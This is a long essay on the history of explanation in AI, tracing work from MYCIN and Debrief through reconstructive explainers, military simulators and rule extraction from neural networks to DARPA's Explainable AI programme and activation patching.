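The simulated pilot could have worked like the bank. Suppose it checked its fuel first and, finding it low, turned for home without checking its missiles. The reruns would give the same results as the table's middle column, but low fuel would be the actual reason, and a programmer would need to know that the missile check never ran. Debrief could have detected this only with information about which rules the pilot applied, the kind of detail that it filtered out and that MYCIN's history tree would have shown.

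## The view that an explanation should be built for the person asking

The reserve pilots who tried Debrief kept wanting to question its answers. People commonly treat explanations this way, as one step in a conversation. A program can draw the material for an answer from a stored record, a design history or a set of reruns, but it still has to determine how much of that material a particular person needs and what to do if that person does not understand.

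### How people explain things to each other

A short question can have several meanings. Suppose the Lisp adviser built with Explainable Expert Systems has told a user that replacing `setq` with `setf` makes a program easier to maintain. If the user then asks "why?", the question could mean "Why does that replacement help?", "Why are you trying to make my program easier to maintain?" or "Why are you doing it by applying transformations?" MYCIN's WHY command always moved up to the next goal, so MYCIN would have explained why it was trying to make the program easier to maintain. Paris observes that most people are asking about the last thing they heard, which here is the effect of the replacement.

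Two people who ask the same question and mean the same thing by it may need different answers. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give an example from MYCIN, which recommended carbenicillin with another antibiotic for a serious bloodstream infection. The rule behind the recommendation did not include the fact that the drugs reinforce each other. A specialist would already know this, but a novice could not make sense of the advice without it.

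Human experts cope with such differences even though they know rather little about the person they are talking to. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models*, print a conversation between a teacher and a student who has to program a calculator. The teacher suggests storing each operator as a number, with 1 for plus and 2 for minus. The student asks whether plus and minus aren't both 1. He has confused these codes with the operators' precedence, which determines which operation the calculator does first. The teacher corrects him and carries on, the student says "Oh... uh... uh...", and the teacher tries another method.

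The teacher could have prevented the confusion if he or she had known exactly what the student believed. The teacher managed without that knowledge because he or she could tell from the student's reactions, even the mumbling, when an explanation had failed.

Human explainers also build on what they have already said. Moore (1993), in *What Makes Human Explanations Effective?*, compared human tutors with Sherlock, a program that trained technicians to find faults in aircraft electronics. If a trainee made the same mistake at two different pins, Sherlock printed the same comment twice. A tutor wrote "As explained before" and focused on what was new. In 24 sessions with 14 students and three tutors, the tutors referred back to an earlier justification in 73% of the cases where an algorithm found a relevant one. They also used many more linking words, such as "because" and "also", which showed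 how one reason related to another. These figures do not measure whether the tutors' approach helped the trainees learn.

### Rating the user and the ideas

Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adjusted its answers to the user's knowledge. MYCIN already had a crude way to do this. A doctor could add a number to WHY to get several rules summarised at once, but people seldom did. In the prototype, the user gave a level of expertise from 1 to 10. Wallis and Shortliffe had rated every concept for its complexity and its importance to understanding the subject.

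The program stored its knowledge as a network of causes and effects. To explain how one thing led to another, it always mentioned the two ends of the chain. Between them, it included concepts whose complexity was between the user's level and two points above it, leaving out what the user probably knew and what would be too hard. If the user asked for more detail, the upper limit rose by two points. The program also mentioned any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's level, and it filled the gaps with broader statements.

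The table shows the result for the question of how hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) causes kidney stones. The chain runs from cause to effect.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule | 9 | 1 | No | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts, cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
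| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At level 6, high blood calcium is too simple to fall within the range, and the program includes it only because of its importance.

The builders also rated the rules for complexity, because two simple ideas can have a complicated connection. When a rule was too hard for the user, the program added a stored sentence of justification. It also distinguished rules that go from cause to effect from rules that go from effect to cause. For example, when a fetus's red blood cells break down, bilirubin builds up in the amniotic fluid. If a user asked why bilirubin implied such a breakdown, the program first explained how the breakdown produces it,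 then warned that the reverse inference is less certain because blood from the mother can have the same effect. This distinction would have helped GUIDON's students, since MYCIN's answers sometimes presented causes and effects in reverse.

The ratings can produce odd results. Under the published rules and numbers, the system would tell a beginner at level 1 about bone breakdown and urinary calcium, because their importance is at least two points above the beginner's level, but it would not tell somebody at level 3. The beginner would get the longer and more technical answer, which is surely not what the builders wanted. The numbers were only illustrative, and better ones might fix this case, but somebody would have to check how they combined at every level.

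Shortening an answer can also make it sound more certain. In the network, the step from bone breakdown to high blood calcium had a certainty of 0.6, and the step from urinary calcium to calcium-based stones had a certainty of 0.5. Multiplying just these two, as MYCIN would have done, gives 0.3. The sample answers omit both figures and use the phrase "is caused by" without qualification.

A single number also describes a person poorly. Wallis and Shortliffe noted that a doctor might know one part of medicine far better than another, and suggested that a program could revise its estimate during a conversation, but left this for later. They also left open how a program could find out why somebody had asked. The number doesn't show this, since a doctor choosing a treatment and a doctor revising for an examination might both choose level 6.

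### Planning an answer and keeping the plan

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, designed a system that could recover when an answer failed. It planned each explanation to achieve a goal, such as getting the user to understand a concept or persuading her to do something, and it kept the plan and any assumptions it had made about her.

The Lisp adviser used this method. When it found a `setq` to replace, its planner started with the goal of making the user want to replace it. The planner then searched a library of strategies that the researchers had based on people's explanations. The strategy it found had one essential part, recommending the change, and two optional parts, persuading the user and making sure she could carry it out. The planner left out the optional parts at first, so the adviser printed only the recommendation.

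When the user typed "Why?", the planner adopted the goal of persuading her, so it needed to find a purpose of hers that the change would serve. The design history listed six purposes, from applying this one transformation to improving the program as a whole. Because the user had asked for a more maintainable program, the planner could assume that she had two of these purposes, improving maintainability and improving the program. It chose maintainability because it was more specific. Her next "Why?" was ambiguous, so the planner used the stored plan, which showed what the adviser had just covered, to choose the reading most people would intend.

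The answer contained the term "generalized-variable", and the user asked what it meant. The adviser defined it as a storage location that any accessor function can name. The user replied "Huh?" The stored plan recorded both the goal, which was to make her understand a concept, and the strategy, which was to define it. The planner therefore kept the goal but changed the strategy, giving as examples the `car` and `cdr` of a cons (the two halves of a pair).

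The system could have avoided some of this if its user model had already listed the term as new to her. In another published example, the user model listed the concept as unknown, so the adviser put the recommendation, the comparison of `setq` with `setf` and the definition into one paragraph. Because the system kept the plan, the user model did not have to be right. When an explanation failed, the system could look for a wrong assumption about the user.

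The method had limits. Users had to phrase their questions in a restricted form of English, and somebody had to write the strategies.

### What Moore and Paris required

From this work and from studies of human advisers, Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, drew up nine requirements:

- *Fidelity*: explanations accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning.
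- *Knowledge from multiple sources*: the system can draw on definitions, facts about the subject, problem-solving methods and a history of the run.
- *Naturalness*: answers follow the patterns people use, and a whole conversation hangs together.
- *Responsiveness*: the system can answer follow-up questions and offer another explanation if one fails.
- *Flexibility*: it has several ways to answer the same question.
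- *Sensitivity*: its answers depend on the user's knowledge and goals, the problem and the earlier conversation.
- *Extensibility*: developers can add kinds of question that nobody foresaw.
- *Portability*: the basic strategies work in more than one subject.
- *Adaptive capabilities*: the system improves its strategies through experience with users.

Full Spectrum Command, thirteen years later, had five fixed questions with one form of answer each, and fell well short of this list.

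Moore and Paris had some evidence that their strategies were portable, because they had reused many of those from the Lisp adviser in the project's other systems, including one that diagnosed faults in a space station. They were less sure how to manage a long conversation, and asked whether a system should ever forget parts of it.

They extended Swartout's objection to canned text to templates, holding that fidelity ruled out both. This seems too strict for MYCIN's templates, which took their content from the rules and changed when the rules did. But the underlying principle, that an explanation must come from the same knowledge the system used to solve the problem, conflicts directly with the next approach.

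### REX and the separate line of explanation

Most of the earlier systems reported what a program had done or the knowledge behind its design. McKeown and Weida's *Highlighting User Related Advice* proposed cutting irrelevant steps from a program's reasoning and reorganising the rest around the user's concerns. Wick and Thompson's *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) went further and allowed an explanation to include reasoning the program had never carried out.

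Wick and Thompson returned to the idea in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They complained that existing explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it, and that the explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps. They argued that a good explanation often has to rearrange the reasoning substantially and bring in more knowledge of the subject, which makes producing one a complex problem in itself.

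Their prototype, REX (for "reconstructive explanation"), treated it as one. According to *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004), the expert system supplied clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected which to pass on. Another module then searched a separate body of knowledge for concepts that would justify these clues, and a last module put the result into English. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes the separate knowledge as a textbook representation of the subject.

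MYCIN's rule about alcoholism and meningitis, for example, went straight from the patient's drinking to the organism. A reconstructive explainer could use these two points as clues and work out the steps between them, through the lungs and the blood, which were not part of MYCIN's reasoning. XPLAIN's explanations also contained facts that the running program did not use, but its writer had used them to create the program. A reconstructive explainer's knowledge need not be connected to how the expert system was built.

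Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the two routes the "line of reasoning" and the "line of explanation", and argues that human experts also follow separate ones. Experts cannot remember many details of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook information, to work out a plausible account. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why people explain things so well.

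It would also let the designers of expert systems use whatever method solved the problem best, even one that users could not follow, because the explainer could present an easier way to reach the same answer. This would answer Johnson's practical objection to designing an agent around its explanations.

Not everyone liked the idea of treating explanation as a separate task. Wick recalls heated discussions of it at workshops in 1988 and 1990, though by 1993 most participants at a similar workshop supported it.

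### Whether a good account can hide a mistake

Suppose a program diagnoses hyperparathyroidism in a patient with kidney stones and high blood calcium, but only because a faulty rule gives this diagnosis to everyone with kidney stones. A reconstructive explainer could justify the diagnosis with the chain in the table above. The medical reasoning would be correct, and the doctor would have no reason to suspect the rule. MYCIN's designers had refused to tidy up its explanations because they feared hiding this kind of fault. People now have the same worry about language models' explanations of their own behaviour.

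One reply is to give different explanations to different people. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, REX's developers meant reconstructions for users and traces for system designers, so engineers could still see what the program had done. This lets engineers debug the program, but it does not help the doctor, who has to act on the advice before an engineer looks at it. Lacave and Diez point out that users need explanations partly so they can reject wrong recommendations.

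Wick argues that reconstruction may also uncover mistakes. People explaining a problem to a colleague often notice something they had missed, and a program that tried to justify its own rules from independent knowledge might likewise find exceptions to them. In the example, this could happen with the next patient, who has kidney stones but normal calcium. The explainer would look for high blood calcium and not find it. It could then report the failure, if its designers had made it do so instead of accepting a looser explanation. For the first patient there would be no failure to report. Wick acknowledges that "serious questions remain open".

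Reconstruction is easier to defend for that first patient, because a sound medical argument based on true facts supports the diagnosis however the program reached it. But the explainer searched only for support for the diagnosis it was given. Wallis and Shortliffe's network also contained a path from cancer in the bones to high blood calcium, so an explainer given a diagnosis of cancer could have produced an equally convincing explanation from the same blood test. To find out whether the program had evaluated cancer as a possible diagnosis, the doctor would need the record of its reasoning.

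## Can explanation be added to an agent already built?

The designers of Explainable Expert Systems thought explanation had to be built in, so they generated each program from a knowledge base that already contained the reasons. They could insist on this because the programs were their own. After Full Spectrum Command, the team at the Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) took on simulators that other people had designed, and had little or no control over the simulated soldiers. Core and colleagues looked for a middle course between demanding the right to rebuild the soldiers and writing a new explanation system for every simulator.

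### Importing a simulator

Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues began with the OneSAF Objective System, an Army simulator still under development, and described the work in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* in May 2005. The explanation system needed three kinds of data: definitions of all the tasks soldiers could perform; the scenario, including the rules of engagement, the equipment and the first orders; and the changing state of the world, such as each soldier's position and health. It copied all this into a relational database, which stores data in linked tables and could cope with a simulator that recorded its variables about once a second.

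A student then chose a soldier, a moment and a question from menus. The system suggested moments when the soldier had started, half finished or completed a task, or had fired his weapon. The list of questions changed with the moment, so "What are you shooting at?" appeared only if the soldier was shooting. Each question had a database query attached, and a template turned the result into an English sentence.

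*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, includes a session in which a student seems to be investigating the death of an enemy soldier called Gligoric. At 2:26 Gligoric reports that he is unhurt. At 4:16 he says that he is withdrawing and, when the student asks about his health, that he has been killed in action. His task entry had evidently not been updated after his death. The student then turns to Private Evans, who at 2:32 was moving into position outside a room in the post office and shooting at somebody about 125 metres away. The student has to work out whether that was Gligoric.

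### Why the soldier threw a grenade

A OneSAF fire team clears a room by following a stored sequence. It chooses a grenade thrower and an order of entry, moves to the door, throws a grenade, waits for the explosion and goes in. The explanation system could use this sequence to tell a user how the team clears a room, but it could not answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?" The sequence did not record the purpose of the grenade, which was to suppress enemy fire before anyone went through the door, or of any other step.

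A simulator can store actions in a way that makes such questions answerable, by listing each action's *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it, and its *effects*, the facts it brings about. A simplified version for the fire team might contain two entries:

- *Throw grenade.* Preconditions: the team is at the door and has a grenade. Effect: enemy fire from the room is suppressed.
- *Enter room.* Precondition: enemy fire from the room is suppressed. Effect: the team is in the room.

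To explain why an agent threw a grenade, a program looks for a later action that needs the effect of the throw. To answer "What else could you have done?", it looks for other actions with the same effect. To answer a "why not?" question, it looks for a precondition that was false. OneSAF's procedures left preconditions implicit and did not represent goals, so Gomboc and colleagues could not support any of these questions.

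Some decisions were even harder to explain. OneSAF's developers assembled large behaviours from small ones with a visual tool, which produced descriptions that another program could read, but they wrote the small ones in Java code. Java code also chose who went in first, so the system could not explain why two soldiers called Morphy and Bisguier led the way. A separate routine fired a soldier's weapon whenever he perceived an enemy, had ammunition and was free to shoot under the rules of engagement, whether or not this was related to his current task.

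The 2005 paper includes a table of 18 questions that the system could answer for OneSAF, Full Spectrum Command or both. They cover topics including health, weapons, location, tasks and targets, but none begins with "why". Gomboc and colleagues say this is because the simulators did not expose the reasoning behind their behaviours. Van Lent and colleagues aimed to address questions about decisions and motives in the project's next stage.

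### Gaps and false trails in the logs

Even factual questions could be answered only from what the game logged. Full Spectrum Command stored the captain's plan but did not log it, so the ICT team had to change the game's source code. The game also logged events instead of positions at regular intervals, so the system usually could not report where a soldier was unless he had just done something like fire a weapon or start a new task. Gomboc and colleagues admit they were learning from their own mistakes.

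The team's version of OneSAF did not record which of the larger behaviours a unit was carrying out, or which soldier had which role in it. The team watched a run and typed in the missing roles, along with the start and end of each phase of the mission. Answers based on these phases were wrong if events departed from the plan, for example because a unit had to withdraw, and the team had to re-enter some of the information for every new run. Later versions of OneSAF recorded the roles automatically, which suggests that the code's owners could fix at least this gap without much trouble.

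More logging would not have solved every problem. In one run, Full Spectrum Command created a task called "Assign Roles" and updated it four times, all within 0.002 seconds, because it was filling in a single task definition piece by piece. Anyone who read the log entries as a soldier's decisions would conclude that the soldier had chosen a task and changed his mind four times. A filter for rapid changes might remove these updates, but a soldier could also become indecisive during a mission, and Gomboc and colleagues thought it might be difficult to tell the two cases apart.

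MYCIN's developers rarely faced this difficulty. They had written the program they were explaining and knew what each entry in its record meant, so an accurate record was enough. The ICT team eventually found it more useful to write new logging code than to extend the old log, and recommended that developers mark which entries together make up one action.

### Three ways to import behaviour

By 2006 the team had a clearer idea of what to do with a simulator that did not store reasons. Core and colleagues describe three options, which differ in how much a person has to add.

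| Import | Suitable behaviour | Work required | When the behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Plans that already include goals, preconditions and effects | Writing an import program | Run the import again |
| Semi-automatic | If-then rules | Labelling the preconditions and effects in each rule | Someone has to check the labels, which sit beside the rule |
| By hand | Anything, including ordinary program code | Getting an expert to write the missing goals, preconditions and effects | Someone has to make the same change in a separate description |

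Rules need labels because their conditions serve different purposes. A rule for firing a weapon might require that the soldier has ammunition, that no friendly soldier is in the way, and that the rule has not already fired. The first is a precondition, the second guards against a reason to abort, and the third is bookkeeping that users don't want explained. An import program cannot distinguish them without labels. Developers could put the labels in comments, which the simulator would ignore but which they would at least see when they edited the rule.

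Writing the description by hand works for any simulator, but the description can go out of date, like Swartout's canned text. If the developers replaced the grenade with covering fire, the soldiers could still explain the grenade.

An up-to-date description can also mislead. Core and colleagues consider a procedure in which a soldier always throws a grenade before entering a room. An expert could correctly add that the purpose is to suppress enemy fire. But the soldier would throw a grenade into an empty room too, and the answer "to suppress enemy fire" suggests that he had considered whether anyone was inside. The added reason justifies the tactic but does not describe his reasoning. A Debrief-style rerun with the enemy removed would show that he still throws the grenade, but Debrief worked only with agents built in Soar.

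### The doctor who would not move his clinic

ICT's next subject was a simulated doctor in a program that teaches negotiation. The student plays a US Army captain whose unit is planning an operation against insurgents near the doctor's clinic. The captain has to persuade the doctor to move to a safer place, preferably without mentioning the operation. The doctor's trust in the captain depends on familiarity (how well he feels he knows the captain), credibility (whether he thinks the captain tells the truth) and solidarity (whether he thinks they share the same goals).

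In the published example, the captain greets the doctor and immediately says he has orders to move the clinic. The doctor points out a girl who lost her mother that day. The captain replies that the place is not safe. When the doctor asks whether the Americans are going to attack, the captain says yes. The doctor refuses to move and goes back to his patients.

An automated tutor then asks the student to find out from the doctor how that "yes" contributed to the failure. The student asks about the doctor's position, learns that the negotiation is over, and asks why it failed. The doctor answers that he no longer trusted the captain. From further questions, the student learns that solidarity decreased when the captain said "yes", because he was committing himself to an act the doctor did not want. The designers hoped to teach the student to be honest but vague, for example by saying that he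 could not discuss operational plans.

These were real "why" answers, but producing them took a good deal of manual work. The log recorded that trust had fallen and the negotiation had failed, but the reasons were in hundreds of Soar rules that governed the doctor's conversation and thinking. The team covered only the rules about trust, linking them to English paraphrases that each explained one step. They also wrote the logical form and query for each of 110 questions, marked the points in the conversation worth teaching, and specified which questions a good investigation should include. Lane, Core and colleagues acknowledge in *Reflective Tutoring for Immersive Simulation* that analysing the exercise and setting the tutor's agenda still needed human support.

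The doctor's physical actions were much easier to explain, because the simulator's developers had already given them preconditions and effects. The student could ask about 16 actions and 17 states of the world. To run the clinic where it was, the doctor needed supplies, the clinic and its patients had to be there, the patients had to be safe, and he had to be neutral. Letting American troops move the clinic could affect his neutrality, but the listed actions also included a move by local people or by the doctor himself. A student further into the negotiation could have concluded from this that he should offer to hire locals, without anyone having to write that argument out. Importing the actions also exposed some bugs in the simulator's model of them.

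The menus were less successful. A student could ask why solidarity had decreased only after asking what had happened to it. The tutor did not account for this, so it could tell the student to ask a question that was not yet on the list. Core, Traum and colleagues (2006) report in *Teaching Negotiation Skills through Practice and Reflection with Virtual Humans* that Army instructors found the long list of questions unnatural and awkward.

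The same paper calls the architecture independent of subject because its overall design did not change in the move from battles to negotiation. That is true of the database, the menus and the route from question to answer, but the team had to find or write new reasons for negotiation.

### TRACE and VISTA

Two other projects tried to explain the behaviour of simulated people at about the same time. Harper and Young presented TRACE at the same meeting as Gomboc and colleagues, the *14th Conference on Behavior Representation in Modeling and Simulation* (2005), run by the simulation standards body SISO. TRACE answered "why" and "why not" questions. It displayed the chain of earlier actions, beliefs, events and perceptions that had led to a chosen action. Its general vocabulary for these causes could be extended to suit a particular simulator. ICT's system used a similar "cause" link between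 a state and the behaviour that had produced it, but offered a wider range of questions and answered them in English.

The company Soar Technology developed VISTA and used it to explain TacAir-Soar, the simulated pilot that Debrief had explained twelve years earlier. In *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006), Taylor, Knudsen and Holt objected that Debrief was too closely tied to the pilot and slowed the pilot down. They used a separate "explanation agent" that monitored the pilot's log and reconstructed the reasons, as REX had done for expert systems. They accepted that this agent would have no direct access to the pilot's decisions.

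To make up for this, VISTA combined the log with written descriptions of air combat and of the pilot's design, including the preconditions of each goal and the larger goal it served. A user who clicked on the goal of intercepting an aircraft could find out why the pilot was pursuing it, what else the pilot might have done, and why it was not doing that. VISTA therefore gave reasons for the behaviour of an agent that already existed. Its developers had a good source for these reasons, since they took the design description from the pilot's design process, and one of the people behind the original VISTA toolkit had also worked on TacAir-Soar.

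As with REX, an explainer that relied on such a description could hide a fault, for example by citing a precondition that the pilot had never checked.

Taylor and colleagues tested VISTA with 12 people, half of them software testers and half engineers who built such agents. The participants watched recordings of three missions and judged whether the pilot had behaved correctly. In one recording it chose the wrong missile, and in another it started the intercept before its rules of engagement allowed. The six people with the explanation display described the pilot's reasoning better, and most of them detected errors more consistently. But their display also showed the enemy's range and bearing, the pilot's goals and the milestones of the mission, none of which the other group could see. The extra data may have helped as much as the explanations did.

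### Reasons that were already in the agent

Gomboc and colleagues concluded that adding the necessary features later was "not feasible without extensive system revision". This seems too strong for questions about who, where, when and how. They had answered many of these for two simulators with some new logging code and some typing. The conclusion is more convincing for "why" questions. The ICT team got reasons without writing them only for the doctor's physical actions, and the simulator's developers had stored the preconditions and effects of those actions before the explanation system was connected.

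So what the agent contains matters more than when someone adds the explanation. An agent that chooses its actions by reasoning about goals may be fairly easy to explain even if its builders never thought about explanation. If an agent follows fixed procedures, someone has to supply the reasons and can only hope they match those of the people who wrote the procedures.

Recent research on agents has kept to the same principle. Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Traces*, use the example of an agent that goes to a restaurant. A log of the trip does not explain why the agent went unless it also records the agent's hunger or the empty fridge, and the explainer also needs the agent's library of plans. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studies agents built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Earlier methods could tell a user why such an agent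 took an action. Winikoff extends them to explain why it took that action instead of another, and finds that the answers become significantly shorter. *Designs for explaining intelligent agents* (2009) offers reusable designs that developers can adapt while they are building an agent.

The owner of a finished simulator made of procedures would have to rewrite it to benefit from either approach. Otherwise, the best source of explanations is the people who wrote the procedures, and they may have moved on or forgotten. Clancey's best source was also the people who wrote the rules when he analysed MYCIN.

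## Is explaining a neural network the same problem?

An officer could at least ask a simulated soldier's programmers why the soldier followed a certain procedure. Nobody writes the procedures a trained neural network follows, and researchers disagree about how much of the earlier work on explanation still applies. Attempts to explain networks go back to the 1980s, and many of them tried to convert the network into rules.

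### Getting rules out of a network

*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes an expert system whose knowledge base was a small neural network. It diagnosed faults at an imaginary lemonade company with eight unreliable gauges. The system justified its conclusions with if-then rules even though its knowledge base contained none, which Gallant found "amusing".

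A smaller example in the same paper shows where a rule can come from. The network chooses among three conclusions by scoring each one. To calculate a score, it starts with a constant, adds the weight of every true fact and subtracts the weight of every false one.

| Conclusion | Constant | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

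Suppose the user has said only that fact 2 is true. The scores so far are 1 for A, −3 for B and 4 for C. The two unknown facts can change the gap between B and C by at most 2, so the program can already rule out B. It then asks about fact 3. If that is true, A rises to 6 and C falls to 0, and fact 1 cannot close the gap. The program can therefore state the rule that if facts 2 and 3 are true, the conclusion is A. This rule holds exactly for the network, although nobody wrote it and the network does not store it.

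Extracting rules from a neural network is easy when the facts feed straight into the scores. Once there are layers in between, there are many more combinations to check and the rules become too numerous to read. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. They date the first method to 1988 and describe a busy decade followed by a decline, possibly because interest in networks had faded. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

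Andrews, Diederich and Tickle warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain their behaviour. They distinguished "decompositional" methods, which derive rules for each unit inside the network, from "pedagogical" methods, which treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. The survey cites the MYCIN group's paper on production rules and Moore and Swartout's work on dialogue, so at least some network researchers of the 1990s knew the earlier literature.

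The best-known pedagogical method is probably TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN uses the network to classify real and artificial cases, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests that ends in a classification) that imitates the network's output. Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can always generate more and use the network to classify them.

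Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two problems about DNA. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. For heart disease, the network was right in 84.5% of test cases, TREPAN's tree in 81.8%, and a tree grown directly from the data by a standard method in 71.0%. The extracted trees agreed with their networks in 85.7% to 95.9% of cases. At the lower figure, the tree and the network disagree in about one case in seven, and in those cases the tree would explain a decision that the network did not make. Even when they agree, the network may have reached its answer in a different way.

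### The DARPA programme

DARPA began planning its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015. Gunning issued the call for proposals on 10 August 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 until 2021. Eleven teams built systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation.

The call describes the problem as partly "the result of AI's success". Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of their steps could serve as the basis for an explanation. They were also expensive to build and failed easily in real situations. Machine learning worked better, but its models represented the world in their own way. The call suggested three strategies:

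- *Deep explanation*: change how a network learns so that its internal features are easier to explain, or train a second network to produce explanations.
- *Interpretable models*: use other kinds of machine learning whose results people can read.
- *Model induction*: experiment on any model from outside and build a simpler model that approximates it.

In his slides for prospective bidders the next day, Gunning listed six questions that users wanted to ask. Some of the older systems had already dealt with several of these questions.

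| DARPA's question | Nearest earlier equivalent |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | MYCIN's WHY command; Debrief's reruns |
| Why not something else? | MYCIN's account of rules that had failed; Debrief's alternative actions |
| When do you succeed? | None |
| When do you fail? | None in a program, though Clancey wanted students to look for MYCIN's failures |
| When can I trust you? | MYCIN's certainty factors, which rated a conclusion and not the program |
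| How do I correct an error? | TEIRESIAS, which helped an expert find and change a faulty rule |

Full Spectrum Command is missing from the table because its five questions all concerned the state of one platoon at one moment and could be answered from a log. To know when the system fails, a user must know how it behaves in situations that have not come up, which the log of a single mission does not record.

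The last question had become harder to answer since TEIRESIAS. Gunning's slides treat correction as "extra credit", and the call for proposals describes it as beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

I have found no evidence that DARPA took the programme's name from the Army game, though its staff had certainly come across the phrase. The call cites van Lent and colleagues' 2004 paper and Johnson's paper on Debrief as examples of earlier work, and its bibliography also lists the 2006 paper by Core and colleagues. Two of these three titles include the words "explainable artificial intelligence", but the call does not say where the programme's name came from. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that they preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because they wanted systems that people could understand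 through effective explanations, and because they were interested in the psychology of explaining. They do not mention the game when explaining this choice. Borrowing seems quite likely to me, but someone at DARPA could also have come up with the same phrase independently.

The programme's "autonomy" problem would have been familiar to the game's developers. Teams were to train a simulated vehicle, such as a drone, to carry out missions. The system would then explain its behaviour in an after-action review, and an operator would decide which tasks to give it in future.

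### What the older researchers thought had been forgotten

Clancey, who had spent years working out why students could not learn from MYCIN's rules, joined the DARPA programme's psychology team. His *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller as the other members.

In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, including Clancey and Hoffman, complain that many explainable AI projects start from an untested idea of a good explanation, such as that it should be simple, and end with an algorithm that implements the idea. They say nobody checks whether the idea was right or whether the algorithm helps anyone. They also object that most systems give every user the same explanation, which ignores more than 40 years of research on what users need.

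The complaint is strongest for difficulties that have nothing to do with neural networks. Suppose the assault squad's controller were a network, and a perfect method showed that it waited because the north exit was open. The officer, the instructor and the programmer would still need different answers, and none of them would yet know why an open exit is a good reason to wait. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review written for DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) discuss four obstacles identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten: an algorithm may be secret, too complex to follow, unreasonable or unjust. Better access to a network's workings helps with complexity. But someone who understands exactly how a program refused her a loan may still want a justification that shows how the refusal is consistent with the law.

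Preece makes a similar case from the history of expert systems. One of his examples is CENTAUR, which he considers arguably the first AI system designed to be explainable. It tracked the data that supported each hypothesis, the data that conflicted with it and the data that no hypothesis accounted for. Preece compares CENTAUR with later methods mainly to argue that explanation should be part of a design from the start, and that developers and users need different things.

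DARPA knew about some of this earlier work. Its call cited research on Explainable Expert Systems, and Gunning and Aha acknowledge that simply summarising a program's inner workings does not adequately explain it to users. The programme also asked Mueller and his colleagues to turn psychological theories into a computer model that could predict how well an explanation would work. They produced useful descriptive models, but the computational one proved too difficult. The older research offered good advice, but nobody could yet make it precise enough to build into a machine.

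### What a network does not contain

The opposing argument was already in print in 1991, when the magazine article *Neural Nets Tell Why* pointed out that an expert system can trace which of its rules led to a conclusion, while a network has only numerical weights.

This difference affects more than MYCIN's kind of explanation, because every early method began with material in human concepts. Wallis and Shortliffe could shorten an answer for a beginner because their program had a chain of named causes to shorten. XPLAIN could trace a question about calcium back to a medical fact because somebody had entered that fact. Even Debrief, which did not read the pilot's rules, had a list of named facts to remove. Researchers studying a trained network have no such material to start from. They have to find out what there is to explain before they can make much use of knowing that a cardiologist and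 a patient need different explanations.

Preece concedes much of this. He notes that nobody in the era of expert systems distinguished real transparency from explanations made afterwards, because transparency seemed achievable. He thought deep networks could not be made transparent with the understanding of 2018, and researchers had turned to substitutes for a trace, such as maps showing which parts of a picture counted most towards its classification.

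The two camps are mostly discussing different stages of the work. The older research is still a good guide to what a particular person needs to hear and whether the explanation has helped. It helps much less with recovering a reason from a network, where comparing individual methods is more useful.

### Debrief's removals and experiments inside a network

Debrief explained a decision by deleting one fact at a time from the simulated pilot's state and rerunning the decision. Some methods for explaining image classifiers do something similar from outside the model. Mueller and colleagues describe how these methods cover part of the picture and check whether the classification changes.

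Debrief, however, altered the pilot's internal view of the situation, so its closest relatives are experiments inside a network. For a given input, each unit in a network produces a number, its *activation*. In *ablation*, a researcher disables a unit or a group of units, runs the network again and measures the change in the output. In *activation patching*, the researcher copies activations from one run into another. With a network controlling the assault squad, the experiment might go like this:

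1. Run the network with the north exit open. The squad waits.
2. Run it again with the exit closed and everything else the same. The squad goes in.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations at one place in the network with those from the second run.
4. If the squad now goes in, that place carries information about the exit that affects the decision. If it still waits, try another place.

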